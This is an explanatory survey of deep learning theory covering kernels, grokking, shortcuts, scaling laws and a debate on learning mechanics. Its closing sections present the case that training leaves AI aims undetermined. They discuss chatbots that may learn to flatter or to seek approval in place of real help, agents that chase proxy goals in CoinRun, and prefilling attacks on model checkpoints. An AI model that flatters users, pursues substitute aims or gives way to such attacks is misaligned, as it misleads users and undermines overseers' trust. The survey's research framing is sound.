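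A network trained to zero error also fits the noise. In the double-descent example with a single feature of 0.05, λ is only 0.0025, and fitting the wrong label completely shifted a new prediction by 2. Ten steps of gradient descent with η = 0.5 would have shifted it by about 0.025.

### When the kernel stays fixed

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel does not change during training if the layers are infinitely wide. In this limit, changes to the output are spread over so many units that each weight moves only a tiny distance, and the slopes stay as they were at the start. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are its initial slopes, so training can change how those features are combined but cannot produce new ones.

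Real networks are far narrower than proofs of this behaviour require. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof for two-layer networks of finite width. It shows that, with high probability, the squared training error falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2), where λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the average initial kernel. To guarantee this with 99% probability for 16 training inputs, the proof needs more than 10¹⁵ hidden units. Narrower networks may behave similarly without a guarantee, but *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a researcher's forum post, notes that ordinary finite networks have outperformed their fixed-kernel equivalents.

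The post also describes a different infinite-width limit, which divides the output by the width instead of by the square root of the width. Individual weights can then move a substantial distance, so the features change. A fixed kernel therefore depends on how theorists scale the weights as well as on width. In the two-weight network, which is as narrow as possible, K(1, 1) rises from 0.5 to 2 by the end of training.

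### Patterns learned one after another

Deep linear networks are the simplest models with a changing kernel. They have several layers but no nonlinearity, so the weights of successive layers multiply together. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe and colleagues worked out how these networks learn by splitting the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with a strength μ. In a table of animals and their properties, for example, a strong pattern might separate birds from fish, and a weaker one might separate robins from canaries.

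Suppose two layers contribute equally to a pattern, so each has weight √s and together they produce strength s. The kernel for this pattern is the sum of the squared weights, 2s, and the error is μ − s. With very small steps, s therefore grows at the rate

2s(μ − s)

Patterns in a deep linear network grow at the same rate as in the matrix factorisation example, so a network whose weights start small also learns its patterns one after another, strongest first.

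A fixed kernel depends on the inputs and the starting weights but not on the labels, so the learning speeds are the same for any labels. In a deep linear network, learning a pattern enlarges the kernel for that pattern, so a strong relationship between inputs and labels speeds up its own learning. Saxe and colleagues also plotted results for a nonlinear network with tanh units, and *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) summarises their results as showing that nonlinear networks closely resemble the linear case. The exact formula still applies only to linear networks with suitable starting weights.

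### Signal and noise when the kernel changes

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, extend the idea of fast and slow directions to networks that learn features. They add up how much training lowers the loss along each direction over a whole run, accounting for changes in the kernel. The directions along which training lowers the loss form the "signal channel", and the rest form the "reservoir".

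Error in the reservoir provably cannot affect the output on any new input. Training changes outputs only by moving the parameters, and this error never moves them, so it can't change the output on training examples either.

For squared loss, they prove the stronger result that changes in the outputs on new inputs are a linear function of the changes on training inputs, however much the kernel has changed. In their experiment, the difference between the current and initial kernels peaked at 4.8 times the size of the initial kernel and ended at 2.4 times. The linear function recovered the changes on test inputs with a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 16.5%. The theorem implies no error, so the discrepancy presumably comes from finite steps or numerical approximation. Calculating the function requires the kernel between training and test inputs throughout the run, so it can explain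 a finished run but can't forecast a new one.

Some noise does get into the signal channel. Litman and Guo argue that mini-batches limit its effect, because a real pattern pushes the parameters the same way in batch after batch while random differences between batches partly cancel. Training 100 times as long multiplies the effect of the pattern by 100 but the effect of the random differences by only 10. Noise also causes a steady drift, which is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

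The results about the reservoir and squared loss need no assumptions about the data, but they do assume infinitesimal steps, a loss that is convex in the outputs, and outputs that vary smoothly with the parameters. ReLU networks do not strictly satisfy the smoothness condition. The argument about mini-batches also assumes that replacing a couple of training examples hardly changes the relevant gradients.

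Litman and Guo derived a training rule from the theory. It updates a parameter only if the square of its average gradient over a batch of b examples exceeds the variance of those gradients divided by b − 1. They used it to fine-tune a small language model on human preferences after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 30% of the pairs. The model reached 64.1% accuracy on clean preferences, compared with 56.6% using the standard optimiser.

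The theory is incomplete for the hardest case, a network that fits every label. Such a network has practically no error left in the reservoir, so the exact theorem doesn't cover the noise it has memorised. That noise can lie only in slow directions, along which training has some effect. *eNTK eigenvalue spectrum*, a blog post that works through the derivation, says that these directions still need a quantitative treatment. For a fixed kernel, Litman and Guo show that once the network fits every label, the noise along each direction adds an error proportional to the squared response of new inputs divided by λ. A slow direction is therefore harmless only if new inputs barely respond to it. The theorems also don't guarantee that the right pattern enters the signal channel, and Litman and Guo list useful signal stuck in the reservoir as one of two ways to fail.

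A follow-up paper, *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026), separates how much training moves a direction from how well that movement carries over to new inputs. A large effect on new inputs can still raise the error if it moves the outputs the wrong way. Amir proves that the same training run can generalise well on inputs from one source and fail on those from another. In general, we cannot predict which will happen from the training record alone, because it leaves out how the network's outputs on the new inputs respond to training.

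### Grokking

Sometimes a network learns the pattern that generalises only extremely late in training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to fill in tables of operations such as modular arithmetic. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size or order.

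In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered almost all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until 100,000 steps, and came close to 100% only near a million. They named this delayed generalisation grokking.

Delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. For one operation on permutations, with 25–30% of the table as training data, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose closer together in time. Networks trained on some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, did not generalise within the limit of 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table.

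Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted all the training pairs, and generalised to the remaining pairs after about 10,000 passes through the data.

The trained network performs addition by rotating around a circle. It converts each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. It does the same for b, then combines the two with identities such as

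cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network scores each possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With only one value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. For k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998. The network adds up the cosines for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer then scores 5 and the same wrong answer about 1.4.

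When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the others improved it slightly. They then tracked the loss during training with only the five frequencies left in, and with only those five taken out. Both losses changed steadily before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the trigonometric algorithm alongside the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped at the end, when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the algorithm.

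### Why the delay occurs

One explanation of grokking is based on the size of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, plotted loss against the norm of the weights. Training loss is typically L-shaped, staying low once the norm is large enough, while test loss is U-shaped. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data at a norm where it generalises badly, and weight decay then slowly reduces the norm to where test loss is lowest. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. In a small test on another task, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) found no high-norm memorising solution and no delay between fitting the training data and generalising, with training and test accuracy both reaching 99% within 100 steps.

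Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation, but Power and colleagues saw it in a million-step run without weight decay. The two experiments differed in task, network and length of training. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) notes that without weight decay the transition tends to come much later and less sharply, so a shorter run could easily miss it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of the weight norm as still unclear.

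In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues instead explain the delay by a shift from fixed to changing features. The network first fits the training data with its initial features, as a fixed-kernel model would, and only later learns features that suit the task. They expect a delay when the main directions of the initial kernel match the task poorly, when the data is sufficient but not plentiful, and when the features change little at first. Smaller starting weights make features change sooner, and *Position* (2025) reports that reducing the weights relative to the target removed the delay in various settings. This explanation is compatible with the weight-norm explanation, because large starting weights can keep the features nearly fixed and weight decay can speed up the change.

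Grokking does not require changing features either. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression, and Amir proved that a model with a fixed kernel can have an arbitrarily long delay. Suppose a direction with λ = 1 accounts for 99% of the initial training loss, and one with λ = 0.001 accounts for the remaining 1% but nearly all the error on new inputs. With η = 0.5, training loss falls by about 99% within ten steps, but the error on new inputs takes 1,386 steps to halve. If each answer becomes correct when its error falls below half its initial size, test accuracy stays at zero for 1,386 steps and then jumps to 100%, even though the error falls smoothly throughout.

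Grokking therefore seems to have several possible causes, all of which make the network generalise later than it fits the training data. The training rule that Litman and Guo derived shortened this delay on modular division from 29,450 steps to 5,950, measured at 95% test accuracy. This is good evidence that noisy updates can prolong the delay, but not that they cause it in every case.

### What a flat test score can hide

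After 50,000 steps, a network that will eventually learn modular division perfectly can have nearly the same scores as one that will never generalise. Both have perfect training accuracy but do badly on the test data. Extrapolating the first network's test curve would wrongly predict that it will keep failing.

Nanda and colleagues used internal measures that revealed progress while test accuracy was still low, but they could define these measures only after they had found the algorithm in a finished network. Nobody has a comparable description of the algorithms behind most of what a large language model does. Smooth loss curves sometimes help too, but in the division run the test loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 before it began to fall, so for most of the delay it wrongly suggested that the network was getting further from generalising.

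Networks with equal scores can use different internal methods, even after they have generalised. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms for modular addition.

### Shortcuts

Learning the easiest patterns first causes problems when an easy pattern is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as the water behind a water bird. If a network learns the shortcut quickly, little error remains to drive it to learn anything else.

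A linear model with two features shows how this happens. Let the label y be 1 for water birds and −1 for land birds. The bird's body gives a feature equal to y, and the background, which fills more of the picture, gives a feature equal to 3y. Training from zero moves the weights in proportion to the features until they reach 0.1 for the body and 0.3 for the background, where the output is 0.1y + 0.9y = y and the error is zero. Swapping the backgrounds changes the output to 0.1y − 0.9y = −0.8y, so the model gets every bird wrong. A model that used only the body would classify every bird correctly with either background.

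A few counterexamples help, but slowly. If 1% of the training photographs have the opposite background and η = 0.1, the model classifies the other 99% correctly after one step. It gets the exceptions wrong until about step 163, when its weights first give the body more influence than the background. A large network can instead remove the remaining error by memorising the few exceptions individually, while still using the background for everything else.

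According to the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, a network needs less data to abandon a shortcut when the intended feature predicts the labels much better than the shortcut does. Developers can widen this gap by collecting examples from more varied places. The theory ranks features by description length, which can give a different order from the kernel's ranking by how fast training can fit them. For example, division modulo 97 has a very short description, but the network trained by Power and colleagues needed about a million steps to learn it.

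## Whether laws for average performance can predict behaviour

It is hard to forecast which rule a particular network will learn, but often easy to forecast its average loss. Developers can sometimes predict the loss of a large language model to within a fraction of a per cent before training it. Some theorists expect a science of neural networks to grow out of regularities like this. Critics doubt that such a science would help predict what a given model will do.

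### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that such a science is already emerging. They named it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics called mechanics. It is meant to predict coarse averages, such as the loss, without following individual weights, much as a physicist can relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without following any single molecule. Its predictions are also meant to be accurate for the typical case, whereas the classical bounds are guarantees for the worst case.

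Simon and colleagues give five lines of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, including deep linear networks and networks with a fixed kernel. Networks become easier to describe as their width or depth approaches infinity. Simple empirical laws describe some overall quantities, such as test loss and sharpness. Theorists can work out the separate effects of some hyperparameters, which are settings developers choose before training, such as step size and width. Different kinds of networks often end up alike; for example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

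On this view, a theory is hard to develop because training is complex, not because researchers can't observe it. Most quantities they can measure in a training run follow no simple law, so they have to find the few that do. The data is also a difficulty, because nobody has a simple description of natural text or images.

On safety, Simon and colleagues argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory identifying the important variables would help with oversight and control. They also hope to support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers could use a theory of training to test that field's assumptions and explain how such algorithms form. These benefits are still hopes, and the predictions that work so far concern loss and hyperparameters.

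### Scaling laws

A scaling law relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. The most widely used form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little data. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many small training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the formula in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes their approach as still the basis of pre-training practice.

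Suppose the small runs give, in round numbers, E = 1.7, A = 400, B = 1,200 and α = β = 1/3. For a billion parameters and 27 billion tokens, the cube roots are 1,000 and 3,000, so the predicted loss is 1.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.5. Multiplying parameters and tokens by eight doubles both cube roots, so the predicted loss falls to 1.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.1. The larger run needs about 64 times as much computation, because computation is roughly proportional to N × D. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 8% to 12%.

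Forecasts of loss can be very accurate. Marin, a team that builds open language models, registered a forecast before training a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less computation than the training run. The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models of particle-physics data and predicted the loss of five larger models, which used up to 113 times as much computation, to within 1%.

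But the formula is easy to get wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data, and as a result developers trained several early language models on too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) blame poor hyperparameter tuning for much of the unreliability of laws fitted to small models. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 random combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

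E is hard to estimate from small models, even well-tuned ones, and it matters more as models grow. Suppose the runs in the example covered models from 16 million to a billion parameters, with data scaled in proportion. A formula with E = 1.5 and exponents of about 0.29 can match the original to within 0.05 over that range. But if parameters and tokens both grow another thousandfold, it predicts a loss of 1.63, while the original predicts 1.78. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the estimates of E varied widely. Leaving E out doesn't solve the problem, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that this gives much poorer fits and exponents that are far too small.

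Researchers are still changing the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* proposes replacing it with a small neural network fitted to the results, and *Predictable Scale (Part II)* proposes a refined law that extrapolates better than Chinchilla's. No theory reliably predicts the exponents in realistic settings, and Simon and colleagues list this as an open problem. A scaling law is therefore a measured regularity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Developers who change the data or the architecture may have to measure it again.

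### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Theory has contributed more directly to choosing the step size. In a standard network, the best step size shrinks as the layers get wider. Suppose a hidden unit computes a weighted sum of 100 inputs, each about 1 in size. One Adam step changes each weight by about the step size, η, so if all the changes push the sum the same way, the sum changes by about 100η. With 10,000 inputs it changes by about 10,000η, so η has to be 100 times smaller for a step to have the same effect.

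The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, extends this reasoning to the whole network. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how the starting weights and step sizes should change with width so that the internal features change by a moderate amount at any width. A developer can then tune a narrow model, with less compute, and use the same base settings for a wide one. In experiments that Simon and colleagues reproduce, the best step size for language models fell with width under the standard rules but stayed nearly constant under μP.

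This is a success for theory, though the proof covers only the limit of infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. Slightly wrong hyperparameters do less harm in larger models, which may be part of the reason. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of random hyperparameter combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, and 28.1% did at 134 million.

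### The sceptics' case and the replies

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, criticised the programme in a series of forum posts in late April 2026. In *Quick Paper Review*, he argues that its applications are weak. He says that most of the theory explains results that were already known, and that engineers told him it had not helped them with large language models. He makes a partial exception for μP, but says that a toy model or experiments alone could have produced the same rules.

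Chan's deeper objection is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. Theorists in 2016 hoped to explain why networks generalise. When those attempts failed, Chan says in the discussion under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, the standard academic response was to aim lower until the result was uninteresting.

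Chan compares the field with astronomy. By the 1930s, astronomers had statistical relationships between the mass, brightness and temperature of stars, but they also knew what the sun is made of and roughly where its energy comes from. Chan regards scaling laws as the counterpart of the statistical relationships. He sees only rudimentary counterparts to the knowledge about the sun, which would be an understanding of how training produces capable systems.

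Simon and colleagues anticipated some of this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. Biologists rely on knowing that matter consists of atoms, but physics does not replace biology or psychology. Simon and colleagues expect theories of small parts of training to be useful in the near term, even if nobody can explain a whole language model. They also point out that the systems worth explaining are recent, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop.

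Dmitry Vaintrob, another researcher, made a similar point in reply to Chan. Before the standard model of particle physics, physicists had separate heuristics, limiting cases and toy examples, each explaining only a small part of what they observed. A theory can look like a failure until enough of these parts fit together. Another commenter suggested that the theory's weak connection to leading language models implies that the important complexity lies in the data. Chan answered that generalisation also depends on the learner's inductive bias, and asked why anyone should assume that a theory of data would do better.

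A few days later, Chan partly changed his mind. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, he credits the research behind μP as a coherent tradition whose predictions have come true in practice. He still thinks the field is far from an established theory of why large networks generalise or which features they learn. In the comments he adds that μP by itself is not relevant to safety.

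Both sides accept that laws for average performance will not reveal the algorithm inside a particular model. Such laws could still help predict behaviour if models with the same loss behaved alike.

### How much the loss reveals

An average over many tokens can hide large changes in a few of them. Suppose a model's probability for the right token falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in a situation that accounts for one token in 100,000. The loss on those tokens rises by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average loss rises by only 0.000022. An error of 0.2%, as in Marin's forecast, is 0.0042 for a loss of 2.1. That is nearly 200 times the rise in the average, so even an excellent forecast of the average loss could not reveal the change. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* found that, in ordinary training, the loss on individual texts rose and fell suddenly while the overall loss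 fell smoothly.

For many standard tests, though, loss is a good guide to performance. Lourie and colleagues rely on a result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pre-training data and the same loss have similar capabilities, even when their sizes and architectures differ. Test scores can also be forecast directly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, 2026) predicts benchmark accuracy for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those of its small experiments. But Lourie and colleagues also cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. On some tasks performance falls as models get larger, and on others it falls and then rises.

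The best-known dispute about such forecasts concerns abilities that seem to appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that small models fail almost completely at some tasks that larger models can do. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 scores 0.1%. At 0.8 it scores 11%, and at 0.95, 60%. The score can therefore seem to jump while the probability per token improves steadily.

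This explains some of the jumps, but according to Lourie and colleagues, choosing the metric carefully reduces the irregularity without eliminating it. A smooth curve also helps forecasters only if they know in advance which task to measure. For some purposes, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, since a computer program with one wrong token may not run.

### Sudden changes between neighbouring checkpoints

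The strongest evidence that loss doesn't always predict behaviour comes from comparing a single model at different points in training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. They used OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of language models whose developers released both the checkpoints and the training data.

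Their tests include a shallow pattern that leads to the wrong answer. In one of them, the prompt contains 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the next problem is 68 − 62, the correct answer is 6, but continuing the pattern gives 33. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3 got 81% of these problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The loss and standard benchmark scores stayed smooth throughout.

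Other tests gave similar results. Some prompts reversed the labels of film reviews, so that the model had to follow the examples instead of its usual associations. Others posed questions with an intuitive but wrong answer, or asked the model to judge whether surprising claims were true, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper. In another test, about 90 harmless biographical facts pointed to Adolf Hitler. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the larger OLMo3 could name him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about his life swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The effects of fine-tuning also varied between checkpoints, including whether training on insecure code made the model more harmful in general.

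Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for the swings. Accuracy on ten common datasets was stable, which rules out general noise. The probabilities of the right and wrong answers also jumped, so the swings are not an effect of the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues described. A failure to follow the answer format can't be the cause, because most of the tests compared the probabilities of fixed answers. Under-training is also unlikely, since the models were trained on 9 to 90 times as much data as is optimal for their size under the Chinchilla rule.

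They also considered oscillations at the edge of stability. One more training step hardly changed the test results, even with a large step size. This rules out jitter from one update to the next, but not a slower swing, because the collapse and the recovery each happened over 20 billion tokens, which is a great many updates. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

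Wen and colleagues favour the explanation that circuits compete for the model's limited capacity. The model learns shallow circuits early in training, and more general circuits then compete with them for the same parameters. The data in each stretch of training may determine which circuits prevail. In a small experiment, they continued training from one checkpoint on different selections of the original data. Accuracy on the arithmetic test kept jumping with random data, stayed high with data from stretches that had favoured the general solution, and stayed low with data from stretches that had favoured the pattern. This supports the claim about data, at least for one test, but it doesn't show that limited capacity is the reason. The developers had shuffled the data, so every stretch was a random sample from the same source. Knowing the overall mix of training data would therefore not have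 been enough to predict which solution the model used at a given moment.

Larger models used the general solution more often. Small ones took longer to reach it or kept using the shallow pattern, and the OLMo3 with 7 billion parameters stayed near 0% on a letter-counting test throughout pre-training. But large models showed the same jumps on harder tasks, and they had no advantage when Wen and colleagues compared models at equal computation. A checkpoint that did well on one dataset did not necessarily do well on a similar one. Performance on two collections of film reviews with reversed labels had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, though correlations between similar datasets were generally higher in larger models.

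The differences can last through later training. Wen and colleagues chose one checkpoint of the larger OLMo3 that did well across their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. After the same further training in mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. They also tried prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. After general fine-tuning that included some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of these attacks and the later one 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final checkpoint, which had a lower loss. These comparisons involve only a few checkpoints of one model, but they show that the checkpoint with the most training, which is the usual choice, is not always the safest.

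Wen and colleagues also tested whether a measure of a network's complexity could identify the good checkpoints, as one would expect if simple solutions generalise better. They tried several measures based on the network's internal activity and gradients, and picked the best layer for each. The average correlations with performance were between 0.35 and 0.56, but random numbers treated the same way reached 0.4. Some checkpoints that generalised well had simple internal activity by these measures, and others had complex activity.

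## The case that training leaves a model's aims undetermined

Neighbouring checkpoints of one language model can have nearly the same loss and still answer the same questions by different methods. Some AI safety researchers think that models with similar training performance can also have different aims. An aim here is an outcome that a system's actions tend to bring about across many situations, whether or not the system has anything like a human wish for it. These researchers argue that gradient descent selects for good outputs on training inputs, and that a system could produce those outputs while pursuing any of a great many aims.

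### The argument in four steps

Different researchers word the argument differently, but it usually comes down to this:

1. Many internal procedures produce the same outputs on the training inputs.
2. The loss depends only on those outputs, so it does not favour one such procedure over another.
3. In situations unlike training, these procedures can lead to very different behaviour.
4. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of what a system will pursue elsewhere.

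The linear model with two perfect solutions already fits the first three steps. For a chatbot, the competing procedures might be "help the user" and "get the user to approve". If the people who rate its answers approve only of real help, both procedures give the same results throughout training.

The second step is easy to overstate. The loss does not depend on how a network arrives at its outputs, but gradient descent still reaches some procedures more readily than others. The worry is that developers did not design this bias and have no good way to check which procedures it favoured.

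A calculation shows what "weak evidence" means in the fourth step. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 25% chance of having the intended aim. A model with that aim would pass the training tests 99% of the time, and a model with a substitute aim would pass 97% of the time. A pass raises the developer's estimate from 25% to 25.4%, or from 90% to 90.2% if the developer started there. The final estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the starting one, which has to come from knowledge of the inductive bias. A test in which the two aims conflict is far more useful. If models with the substitute aim pass it only 10% of the time, and models with the intended aim still pass 99% of the time, a pass raises 25% to 77%.

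### Grown, not crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most pessimistic version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". Engineers write and understand the code that adjusts the parameters, but the AI itself is the parameters, which nobody chose one by one. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page of the book's online supplement, attributes a common misunderstanding to this distinction. Some engineers object when they hear that nobody understands AI, because they take it as a remark about the training process, which they understand well.

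This description of training is mostly right, though Nanda and colleagues did work out the algorithm inside a small network. But it is a claim about what we don't know, so we can't use it to predict what a trained system will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares turn to evolution for that prediction.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* begins with the example of squirrels. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, and a squirrel that stores nuts is more likely to survive the winter and breed. In principle a squirrel could store nuts because it wanted offspring and planned for the cold, but that would take a sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have evolved one. An instinct to hoard could evolve much more easily. Human appetites have a similar history. Sweet food was usually nourishing for our ancestors, and a taste for sugar was easier to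 evolve than a concept of nutrition. The taste remained after people learned to make junk food.

In this comparison, gradient descent corresponds to natural selection and low loss to having offspring. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to select whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour at the time, and they expect the resulting drives to persist when the system becomes more capable. They suspect that chatbots have already acquired something like an impulse to flatter, which is harmful when a user is losing touch with reality. The idea that easy mechanisms come first is consistent with the results on shortcuts.

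*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* concedes that natural selection has to describe a whole brain in a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent sets every parameter directly. It argues that this difference makes matters worse. On this account, evolution had so few genes to work with that building a real friend was a simple way to build an animal that looked like one. A network has room to store an enormous number of patterns of friendly conversation instead. This argument assumes that gradient descent is less biased towards simple solutions than evolution is, and the paper measures neither bias.

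Evolution is evidence that a process can select for one result and produce creatures that pursue others, but it doesn't establish how often gradient descent has a similar effect. Critics also dispute whether the two processes are similar enough to compare.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Experiments on neural networks give more direct evidence. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of a run. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from one pre-trained checkpoint, varying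 the seed and how they set the starting weights. They then tested all the copies on distorted photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy | Standard deviation, points | BiT: average accuracy | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undistorted | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
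| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to which copies handled distortion best. Pairs of copies also disagreed on the labels for 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs from the same classes, though some of that increase is expected when most answers are wrong.

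In the same table, pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, while the spread between copies was only 2.4 points. The seed made a difference that could not be seen in the test score, but the architecture, data and training procedure the copies shared determined most of the outcome.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in models meant for practical use. Ten versions of a model that detects eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Copies of BERT, an early language model, relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees depending on the random seeds used in both pre-training and fine-tuning.

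"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" distinguishes underspecified problems from those in which the training data favours the wrong feature. In one earlier study, a network that diagnosed skin lesions relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink predicted cancer in that data, so a network that ignored it would have had a higher loss. Every network trained on the data should therefore have the same fault. In an underspecified problem, a sound solution would score just as well, but training is not guaranteed to find it.

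### The agent that ran past the coin

Agents that play games pursue goals in a more obvious sense than image classifiers do. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied agents in CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

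In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but gets little reward, because it appears to pursue something else. To distinguish this from plain incompetence, we can compare two probabilities for the path τ that the agent takes. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability that an agent with some goal would take that path, averaged over possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability that an arbitrary rule for choosing moves would produce it, averaged over such rules. The agent's behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation if reward is low and p_agt(τ) is, on average, larger than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. That probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved.

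The CoinRun network had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far. A single training run had therefore taught the actor to move right and the critic to predict high reward at the wall, two different substitutes for the coin.

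Agents in other games also learned substitutes for the intended goal. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. Another agent, trained in mazes where keys were scarce, earned reward only for opening chests. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

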